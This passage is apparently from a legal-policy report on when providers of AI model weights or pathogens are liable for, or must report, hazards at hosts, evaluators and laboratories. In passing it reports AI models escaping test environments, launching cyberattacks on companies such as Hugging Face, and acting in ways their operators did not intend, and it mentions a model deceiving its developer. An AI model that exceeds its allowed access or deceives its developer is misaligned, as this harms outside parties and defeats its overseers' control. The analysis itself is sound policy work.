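A provider that keeps some control after the transfer may have to investigate more. Section 308, quoted in *Negligent Entrustment*, covers letting someone use a thing the provider still controls, and it applies if the provider "knows or should know" of the danger. A developer that holds the decryption key and can cut off its host arguably still controls the weights. Under this untested reading, a developer with better technical control would have a stricter duty to find out how the host behaves.

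### Failing to warn the recipient

A competent recipient can also cause harm because the provider didn't tell it about a danger. Section 388 makes a supplier liable if it knows or has reason to know that a thing is dangerous, has no reason to believe the users will realise this, and does not take reasonable care to inform them. A federal court in Virginia considered the limits of this rule in *Goodbar v. Whitehead Bros.* (1984), where foundry workers with lung disease sued the companies that supplied the foundry's sand. The workers lost because the foundry already knew about the dangers of silica dust and was better placed to warn its staff.

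A cloud company likewise needs no warning that weights are valuable, and Irregular knew that models could break into computers. But a developer may know something specific to its own model, such as a tendency to treat real companies as part of a simulation. If the developer keeps this from an evaluator, the evaluator's general expertise does little to excuse the developer.

The Supreme Court of California described a similar failure in *Tarasoff*. The US Veterans Administration had arranged for a mental patient to work on a farm without telling the farmer about the patient's background. The farmer let the patient come and go freely outside working hours, and the patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her. A federal court held the Veterans Administration liable for her death.

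Giving a recipient false reassurance can be worse than saying nothing. Under Section 311, which the Tennessee Supreme Court quoted in *Grogan v. Uggla*, a person who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when someone reasonably relies on it. Dugway issued death certificates for anthrax that was still alive, which would fit this description well if anybody had fallen ill.

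### Is the audit worth its cost?

To decide whether a provider was careless, courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* in 1947. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If the precaution only makes the loss less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

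Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit of a host costs $2 million. Without it, the chance that somebody steals the weights and causes a loss of $500 million is 3%. With it, the chance is 2%:

- Burden of the audit: $2 million
- Reduction in expected loss: 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million

On average, the audit saves $3 million more than it costs, so a developer that skips it is negligent under the formula, even though the theft probably won't happen either way. Most of the loss would fall on strangers, but the formula includes their losses as well as the developer's.

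The answer changes quickly if the estimates are wrong. This table shows how much the audit reduces the expected loss under different assumptions:

| Reduction in probability | Loss of $50 million | Loss of $500 million | Loss of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $50,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| 1 percentage point | $500,000 | $5 million | $50 million |

The $2 million audit is worthwhile in three of the six cases, but nobody has good enough data on weight theft to choose among the six. The effect of an audit is equally uncertain, as the inspections at Dugway showed.

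The formula can still narrow the dispute. For a loss of $500 million, the audit pays for itself if it lowers the probability of that loss by at least 0.4 percentage points. Security experts may be able to say whether a reduction that large is plausible for a particular host even if they cannot estimate the probability. Otherwise a jury will probably compare the developer with its competitors. Under California's standard instruction, which contains no formula, jurors consider only what a reasonably careful person would have done.

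An injured person must also prove that the lack of an audit caused the harm. This would be fairly easy if the fault resembled the open internet connections at Irregular, which a simple check would have revealed. It would be much harder if a dishonest technician at a host had copied the weights, since an ordinary audit might have missed him. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often accept weaker evidence of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

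Section 390 and Section 324A, which covers safety services, apply only to physical harm. According to Ramakrishnan, if a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, the company currently has no tort claim for the cost of investigating and protecting itself. The companies whose systems models entered from Irregular's test networks might face this problem. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts consider a new duty for such cases.

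The threat of a lawsuit also weakens once the loss exceeds what the developer owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, while an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%. The extra $40 million reduces society's expected loss by $1 billion. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so its expected loss falls by just $25 million. If it must pay whether or not it was careful, the advanced programme isn't worth the extra money to it. Under a negligence rule, the developer has a better reason to buy the advanced programme, because doing so might help it persuade a jury that it was careful and so avoid a ruinous judgment.

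### Does inspecting make a provider more liable?

A provider's lawyer might nevertheless advise it to stay away from the recipient's premises. The argument has four premises:

1. A provider that never inspects owes outsiders little or nothing.
2. Inspecting is a safety service, and a provider that performs it badly is liable to the people it should have protected.
3. Anything the inspectors find is evidence that the provider knew.
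4. The extra liability outweighs the benefit of preventing accidents.

§ 324A solidly supports the claim that an inspector can be liable. As quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Ricci v. Quality Bakers of America Co-Op. Inc* (1983), it applies to anyone who undertakes a service for another, even free of charge, that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. Their carelessness makes them liable for physical harm if it increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty the other party owed the victim, or if somebody relied on them.

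A leading example is *Wilson v. Rebsamen Ins., Inc.* (1997), in which the Supreme Court of Arkansas ruled that a consulting firm owed a duty to an injured third party. The firm had agreed to carry out safety inspections and maintain safe premises at a construction site. California also lets workers sue a safety consultant hired by their employer. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, the consultant may be liable even if it did not take over all the employer's safety duties.

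Courts have found other inspectors not liable. In a Vermont case described in *Torts inspection by liability insurer* (2014), a worker died when his forklift tipped over. His widow argued that his employer's insurer had inspected carelessly and failed to warn about unapproved towing attachments, but the court ruled for the insurer. The Georgia Court of Appeals (1982) rejected a claim over an elevator inspection because the injured person had not relied on the inspection. Courts have also distinguished an inspection that an insurer makes for its own purposes from a promise to keep the building safe.

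A developer that audits a host usually resembles these insurers more than the Arkansas consultant. It audits to protect its own property, it doesn't take over the host's security, and an audit that misses a fault normally leaves the risk unchanged. The developer can further reduce its exposure to liability by telling the host in writing not to cancel its own inspections. Its exposure would be greater if it ran part of the site's security or told others that the site was safe.

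Publishing a general safety policy probably creates less risk of liability than inspecting a recipient does. In *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream & Dairy Stores* (2003), a Kansas court decided that a shop's emergency plan was not an undertaking to shelter its customers from tornadoes. On similar reasoning, an injured stranger would have had difficulty enforcing Anthropic's old promise about third-party environments.

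The argument's weakest premise is that a provider has no duty if it does not inspect the recipient. That may be true of an insurer, which did not supply the forklift. But under the reasoning in *Stevens*, someone who handles an exceptionally dangerous thing already has a duty to the public, and Ramakrishnan's tester example extends that duty to checking a recipient. A provider of a dangerous model may therefore be careless if it fails to inspect.

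The worry about evidence is much better founded. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that a company can use records of its investigations to show that it was careful. But the same records can also be evidence that it knew of a danger, and a jury may then award punitive damages on top of compensation. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives AI developers a reason not to investigate the risks of their own models.

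Knowing about a serious fault hurts a provider's defence most when the provider ignores it. If the developer in the earlier example receives the report about old logins and makes the host close them before sending new weights, the report helps its defence. If it ignores the report and sends the weights anyway, its defence is weaker than if there had been no audit. The argument against auditing therefore has some force for a company that does not intend to act on what it finds, and for one that shares only ordinary models. It is poor advice for a developer that shares dangerous weights and is willing to withhold the next model until the host has fixed the fault.

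### Safe harbours and penalties

A legislature could remove much of the remaining worry with a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who meets certain conditions. Under this rule, an inspection would not by itself create a duty to outsiders, and a provider would not be liable for faults that a competent inspection missed. Some US states already protect workplace insurers in a similar way. The protection should require prompt action on serious faults, because otherwise a company could find one, do nothing and keep its immunity. The rule should also set a minimum standard for inspections, so that a brief tour like the one described by staff at a foreign nuclear site would not qualify.

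Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider penalties instead. A developer that wrongfully injured someone would owe extra damages if it had not made reasonable efforts to discover and disclose the harm, or had not employed independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors might have to pay personally. A legislature might also penalise a developer for not taking a precaution that a comparable company already took.

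Penalties would affect a provider that never checks on its recipients, whom a safe harbour cannot influence. A safe harbour would be more useful to a provider that wants to check but fears that the records could be used against it. The two could work together, though Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules would be enough. He wants independent parties to have the legal power to check developers' precautions before anyone is hurt.

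### What an indemnity does for outsiders

A provider may try to shift the cost of outsiders' claims to the recipient through an indemnity, which is the recipient's promise to reimburse it. An indemnity binds only the provider and the recipient, as do the liability terms in agreements for biological material, so an injured outsider can still sue the provider.

Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $100 million for an injury caused partly by a small evaluator. The evaluator has promised a full indemnity but has only $5 million. The developer still owes the injured people $100 million and can recover at most $5 million from the evaluator, unless the evaluator has insurance. An indemnity from a large cloud company is worth more, unless the contract caps it.

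An indemnity can also make the provider less careful. A provider that expects a rich recipient to pay for everything has less reason to spend $2 million on an audit. The recipient has more reason to improve its security, which may be the better result if the recipient knows its own premises well. But neither party's incentives help much when the loss is more than the two can pay together.

If the recipient is the US government, an outsider may prefer to sue the developer. People can sue the government for negligence only under the Federal Tort Claims Act, and Stevens's widow had to concede that she could not bring a strict liability claim against it. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

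### Arguments since the 2026 incidents

Some lawyers think AI developers should face strict liability. Porcaro made the case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), eight days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with a model whose harmful behaviour no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model may itself be negligent.

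Weil's concern applies less when a recipient leaves a password exposed or a network open, since ordinary precautions would have worked. Strict liability would still help the victim, who would not have to prove what the provider knew. But it could make developers unwilling to share models with universities and testers, whose work they could not fully control.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares an escaping model with the water in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the English case from the 1860s in which a landowner was liable when his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. English courts have since confined the rule to isolated escapes from land, and it applies to the person who keeps the dangerous thing there. If a model escaped from an evaluator's computers, that person might be the evaluator rather than the developer that provided access.

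Others expect existing law to adapt. An essay in Lawfare argues that, with some adjustments, negligence and product liability can cover AI agents. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, the legal scholar Lior told Insurance Business that tort law is very flexible and, given the lack of regulation, the only thing available. The American Law Institute is working on principles for AI.

Courts have not yet settled when a provider is liable for a recipient's carelessness. On 16 November 2026, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over its models' cyberattacks, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking consumer protection law. The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own test environment, so even a clear victory for California might not decide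 what duties a developer has when its models escape from a contractor's test environment.

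## Whether a provider must report hazards it sees at a recipient's site

A court usually considers a provider's duties only after someone has suffered harm. A reporting law could prompt a warning earlier, while the problem at the recipient's site is still only a hazard, but most existing laws don't. The table lists the main rules that might apply to AI models or pathogens, and a nuclear rule for comparison.

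| Rule | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline | To whom | At a recipient's site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Death or other serious harm that a model leads to | Without undue delay | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Incident: yes. Hazard: no |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Developers that signed the Code | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | As above | Incident: yes, including theft of weights. Hazard: no |
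| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Incident: yes, but theft of weights only if it causes death or injury. Hazard: no |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | As in SB 53 |
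| Select agent rule, 42 CFR 73.19 | "An individual or entity" | Theft, loss or release | Immediately, then a form within seven days | CDC or APHIS, and the police for theft or loss | Incident: yes, though probably only the recipient must report. Hazard: no |
| US grant rule, 2 CFR 200.113 | Organisations with federal grants, and those they fund | Credible evidence of fraud, bribery or similar offences connected with the grant | Promptly | The funding agency and its inspector general | Only those offences count |
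| NIH Guidelines on engineered genetic material | Institutions that do the research | Significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses | 30 days, or immediately for some exposures | NIH | Both count, but the recipient must report |
| Nuclear rule, 10 CFR Part 21 | Suppliers and operators of nuclear facilities | A defect or violation that could create a substantial safety hazard | 2 days, then a written report within 30 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Hazard: yes, if the provider is responsible for the faulty item |

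### The AI laws

The reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act covers "serious incidents". The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several listed harms, as quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on a related article. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* lists four kinds of harm, the first being death or serious harm to a person's health. Recital 115 of the Act mentions accidental model leaks only in its passage on cybersecurity. Under Article 55, a developer must therefore address a host's carelessness but need not report it until it leads to harm.

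The Code of Practice goes further and gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code lists such a breach as a separate category, so a theft seems to count even if nobody has used the stolen model yet. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. For most other harms, it is 15 days from when the developer learns that its model was involved, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

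The Code also requires developers to give outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A host's technician can use that channel, but the Code does not require the host to report. Near misses appear in the Code only as supporting data for reports on more serious incidents.

California's threshold is higher. The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), makes unauthorised access to weights a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copied a frontier model's weights from a host but never used them, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state. Loss of control of a model also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The only category that does not require harm is a model deceiving its own developer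 in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

New York and Illinois use the same definition (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). New York's legislature originally passed a broader one that included theft of weights and critical failures of a developer's controls, if these gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. That wording might have covered some hazards at a host, but the state dropped it when it aligned its law with California's.

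### Pathogens, grants and nuclear parts

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* requires an immediate report when a select agent is stolen, lost or released, even if nobody falls ill and even if a missing agent is later found. The rule applies to "an individual or entity", which could literally include a visiting scientist from the laboratory that sent the vial. But the report must include the room, the quantity and the number of people exposed, so the rule is probably meant for the laboratory that holds the agent. The rule does not list a broken lock or an untrained technician as a reason to report.

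The grant rule is mainly about money and crime. A grantee that found credible evidence of fraud at a laboratory it funded would have to tell the government. Poor airflow at that laboratory is not fraud, although lying about it to obtain the grant might be. The NIH Guidelines come closer to what is needed, because they require an institution to report a significant violation even if nobody was exposed. But they apply only to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and the duty falls on the institution doing the work.

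Part 21, set out in eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, shows what a duty to report hazards looks like in detail. Suppose a company sells a safety valve for a reactor and later finds that it departs from the contract's technical requirements:

1. Staff record the departure, and the company then has up to 60 days to work out whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send an interim report by day 60.
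2. If the answer is yes, staff must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days.
3. The director has two days to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), preferably by fax, and 30 days to send a written report.

The NRC might therefore first hear of the valve about 69 days after the company recorded the problem, although the company must evaluate the problem as soon as practicable. A company that lacks the skill to evaluate a fault must inform its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate it. It must also keep a list of its customers for ten years. Laboratories that send out inactivated pathogens have no equivalent duty.

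But the director must report only what is within the organisation's responsibility. If the valve company's engineer visits the reactor and notices that the gate is unlocked, Part 21 does not require a report about the gate. Even under this strict rule, a provider is responsible only for what it supplied. The recipient and its inspectors must deal with the recipient's general carelessness.

### How long disclosure takes now

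Manifold Security has listed 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the incidents date from July 2025 to September 2026, and the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

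Manifold sells security products for AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps*, 2026), so it benefits when companies worry about such incidents. It also chose what to count. But the dates of public incidents are fairly easy to check, and 70 days is plausible compared with the cases at Irregular.

The 70-day median includes both the time a company takes to discover an incident and the time it then takes to disclose it. In Google's case, a reporting deadline could have shortened only the last seven weeks, between Irregular's notice to Google and the public disclosure. The median also excludes undisclosed incidents. Manifold's list had 59 incidents on 30 October, so it could include one from September only if the disclosure took less than two months. The typical delay is therefore probably longer than 70 days.

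### Unencrypted weights on a shared server

Suppose a developer's engineer visits a cloud host to repair a fault and finds an unencrypted copy of the weights on a server that other customers also use. She sees no sign that anyone has copied it.

None of the AI laws in the table requires the developer to report the unsafe copy. The developer should still ask the host to preserve the server's access logs before anyone moves or encrypts the file, because the logs may be the only evidence of a theft. If the logs show a theft, a developer that signed the EU Code has five days to report it. California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. If the host kept no logs, nobody can tell whether the unsafe copy was a hazard or an incident.

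The engineer's discovery does limit what the developer can say in public. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose the framework promises that all unreleased weights are encrypted. Before the visit, the developer could honestly have said it was keeping that promise, but once the engineer has told her managers, it can't say so until the host fixes the server. Breaking the framework can itself cost the developer up to $1 million per violation.

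This is a useful incentive to fix the server, but a company could also respond by sending fewer engineers. The host has no duty to report under SB 53. Google and Microsoft develop models too, but each has to report only incidents that involve its own models.

### BSL-3 work in a BSL-2 room

A virologist's institution has sent another laboratory samples of the MERS virus, a coronavirus that has killed about a third of the people known to have caught it. When she visits the laboratory, she sees staff growing the virus in a BSL-2 room, although US guidance recommends BSL-3 for this work.

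MERS virus is not a select agent, so the rule on theft, loss and release does not apply. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* is guidance, so ignoring it does not automatically break the law, though a grant or contract may make it binding. If the staff had genetically altered the virus and the laboratory was subject to the NIH Guidelines, the laboratory would probably have to report a violation within 30 days. The visitor would have no such duty, but she could tell the laboratory's biosafety committee, which would then know about the violation.

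The answer may change if the virus is the select agent that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. Working in the wrong room is still not reportable under the rule. However, the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3* counts any escape beyond the containment area's primary barriers, which include safety cabinets, as a release. If the virologist sees someone spill a culture on an open bench, the laboratory must notify the CDC immediately, even if nobody falls ill.

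She may also have misunderstood what she saw. Laboratories routinely test patients' samples for MERS at BSL-2, and the stricter advice applies mainly to growing the virus. Before complaining to anyone outside, she should ask what the staff were doing. If the laboratory is abroad and has no American funding, her best remedy is probably to persuade her own institution to send nothing more until the work moves to a safer room.

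### A test environment with two customers

While working for one developer, an evaluator discovers that one of its test environments, which it believed was isolated, has an open internet connection. It then finds that it used the same environment to test another developer's model.

The EU Act and the state laws apply to developers, so the evaluator has no duty to report under them. Its contract with the second customer determines whether it must tell that customer, and a typical contract covers only problems in the customer's own tests. In July 2026, Irregular warned its other customers within days, which suggests that a reputable evaluator has good commercial reasons to warn them. An evaluator that feared losing a large customer might not warn the others.

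Part 21 would deal with this case better than any AI law does. It defines a nuclear component to include testing and consulting services associated with the hardware, so a testing company can itself supply something defective. Under a similar rule for AI, the evaluator would have to assess the open connection or tell every affected customer within five working days. The limit that excused the valve company from reporting the gate would not apply, because the faulty environment belongs to the evaluator.

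If the evaluator has promised the first developer to keep its tests secret, it can usually still warn the second by giving the dates and the fault without saying who else used the environment. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe a related problem among independent researchers, who often report a flaw to only one of the several developers it affects. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports in a standard form and pass them to everyone affected. Such a centre could also hide the evaluator's customers from each other, although developers might still guess who the others are if there are only four or five.

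### What the employee may or must do

Suppose the engineer's employer decides to say nothing about the unencrypted weights. Her own legal duty is even narrower than the company's, because most of the rules in the table apply to organisations. Part 21 is unusual in making individual directors and responsible officers liable to a civil penalty if they knowingly fail to notify the NRC, but it does not make ordinary engineers liable.

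Professional codes are more demanding. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society for computing professionals, requires its members to report signs of risks in computer systems that might result in harm. According to its code, whistleblowing may be necessary if managers do not act, but misguided reports can also do damage. The society can expel a member who ignores the code, but this is a weak threat because people can work on AI without its permission and usually without any licence. Civil engineers who need a state licence to work face a stronger threat, since they can lose it.

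An employee who reports a hazard also needs protection. SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to silence or punish employees who report a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer responsible for protecting weights probably qualifies. A salesperson who saw the same hazard probably doesn't, and would need to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of suspected legal violations, and leaving a file unencrypted may not be illegal.

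The employee must reasonably believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Although the host is at fault in this case, the definition includes the developer's "storage" of a model, so she could argue that choosing this host, and leaving the weights there after her warning, is part of how her employer stores them. No court appears to have ruled on the point, and she would still have to connect one unencrypted file to a danger on that scale.

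These provisions protect the evaluator's staff and the host's technicians only if their employer is itself a frontier developer, and then only for reports about that employer. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects people, including contractors, who report breaches at another organisation they came into contact with through their work. It also covers potential breaches that are very likely to occur, but not hazards that break no rule.

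The virologist may be in the best position of the three if she works for an American institution with a federal grant. A US statute protects grantees' employees who tell an inspector general or certain other officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. The statute protects her job but not her collaboration with the laboratory she reports.

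Confidentiality clauses matter as much as these protections. A hosting contract typically forbids the developer to reveal what it learns about the host's security, except where the law requires disclosure. This exception is of little use for hazards, because no law requires their disclosure. A statutory duty to report would therefore allow willing developers to report hazards, as well as compel unwilling ones to do so. Lawmakers could instead allow reports without requiring them, by voiding any clause that prevents a developer from reporting to a named authority.

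### The case for a legal duty

The main argument for a duty to report is that outsiders rarely see these hazards. A neighbour can see smoke from a factory, but not an unencrypted file or a virus in the wrong room. The recipient's staff and the few visitors it admits are mostly the only people who can, and a provider's experts are among the visitors most likely to understand the problem.

The recipient's own staff see far more than any visitor, which is a good reason to impose a duty on recipients as well. That duty does not replace the provider's, because the recipient may not know about the fault, as Irregular did not, or may have caused it and prefer to hide it.

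Supporters also point out that reporting takes little effort. SB 53 requires little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena argue that when a report requires so little, the law can reasonably cover a wider range of events, including theft of weights and loss of control that have not yet hurt anyone. They doubt that OpenAI had to report even the attack on Hugging Face, and they note that a government would learn little from a law triggered only by mass harm.

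Besides filling in the form, a company will have lawyers read it and may face investigators, and in a lawsuit the report may become evidence that the company knew about the danger. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and details later, with strong confidentiality. Those measures would reduce the burden considerably, though a company that expects a lawsuit will still hesitate to report.

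A report also achieves little if the authority does not act on it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a US agency receive reports and then help change the developer's security procedures. California's emergency office can pass reports to other authorities, but SB 53 does not give it the power to make a developer change anything. The office's first public summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

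### The case against

Recipients may refuse visits if every visitor has to report what they see. This is a serious objection, because the Wuhan institute's staff would have had much less reason to admit their shortage of trained technicians if the American visitors had been legally required to report hazards. A developer can still insist on an inspection before it sends a recipient the next model, and if the law binds every developer, the recipient cannot avoid this by switching to one that asks less. Such pressure works poorly on a foreign government laboratory or on the developer's own government.

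A company might also file reports to harm a rival. Google and Microsoft host Anthropic's models while competing with it, so each side could embarrass the other by reporting trivial faults. Even a report made with honest motives can have serious consequences, as when the flaw that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 led to the export order. Penalties for knowingly false reports would deter the crudest abuse. It would help more to require the authority to hear the recipient's side and confirm the fault before acting publicly, except in an emergency.

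False alarms are the easiest objection to examine with numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that providers make 1,000 visits a year and that 20 of them reveal a serious hazard. Visitors report 90% of the serious hazards, and wrongly report something harmless on 10% of the other visits:

- Correct reports: 0.9 × 20 = 18
- False alarms: 0.1 × 980 = 98
- Share of reports that are correct: 18 ÷ 116, or about 16%

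If each report takes an inspector two days to check, checking all 116 would take 232 days, about one person's working year, and finding 18 serious hazards is worth that time. But if only two visits in 1,000 reveal a serious hazard, inspectors would get about 102 reports, fewer than two of them correct, and would probably start to skim them.

A narrower law would improve these odds. If it listed specific conditions, such as unencrypted weights on a shared machine or an open connection in a supposedly isolated test network, visitors would make fewer mistakes. With 20 serious hazards and a false alarm on only 1% of the other visits, inspectors would receive 28 reports, about two thirds of them correct. However, the list would omit any hazard that its drafters did not foresee.

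If providers must report the hazards they see, they also have a reason not to look. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies may similarly skip or weaken risk assessments if the results trigger reports, and they recommend minimum requirements for the assessments. For hosts, the equivalent would be a minimum number of inspections, which would cost far more than a form.

### Near misses in aviation

The aviation industry has tested some of these arguments for half a century. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The evaluator with two customers is in much the same position as United.

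The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the reports the following year. Anyone involved in aviation can report an unsafe condition or a near miss to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names and sends out alerts about urgent hazards. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident.

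NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year, which is strong evidence that people will report hazards in large numbers when they trust whoever receives the reports. Because the system is voluntary, its success is much weaker evidence for a legal duty to report. It also counts against sending AI hazard reports to CAISI, the US government's model testing centre, because CAISI belongs to the department that restricted Fable 5.

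European aviation law requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and certain others to report listed occurrences that may pose a significant risk to safety, generally within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. It also limits how far reports can be used to assign blame and provides a voluntary channel for reporting anything else. Compulsory reporting of dangerous conditions can therefore work alongside confidentiality, at least in an industry that already has strong regulators.

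Pilots are an imperfect comparison because they often report their own errors, and the waiver gives them a personal reason to do so. An engineer who reports a hazard on a host's server has no error of her own to be forgiven, so the law would have to offer her something else, such as protection from dismissal and from the confidentiality clause.

Anonymity is also much harder to provide than in aviation. An alert about a misleading chart at a busy airport reveals little about which of thousands of pilots misread it. An alert about unencrypted weights at "a large cloud company that hosts a competitor's model" could fit only a handful of companies, and it would help thieves find the weights if it went out before the host fixed the server. An AI version of the system would have to warn other hosts about the type of fault while keeping its location secret until it was fixed.
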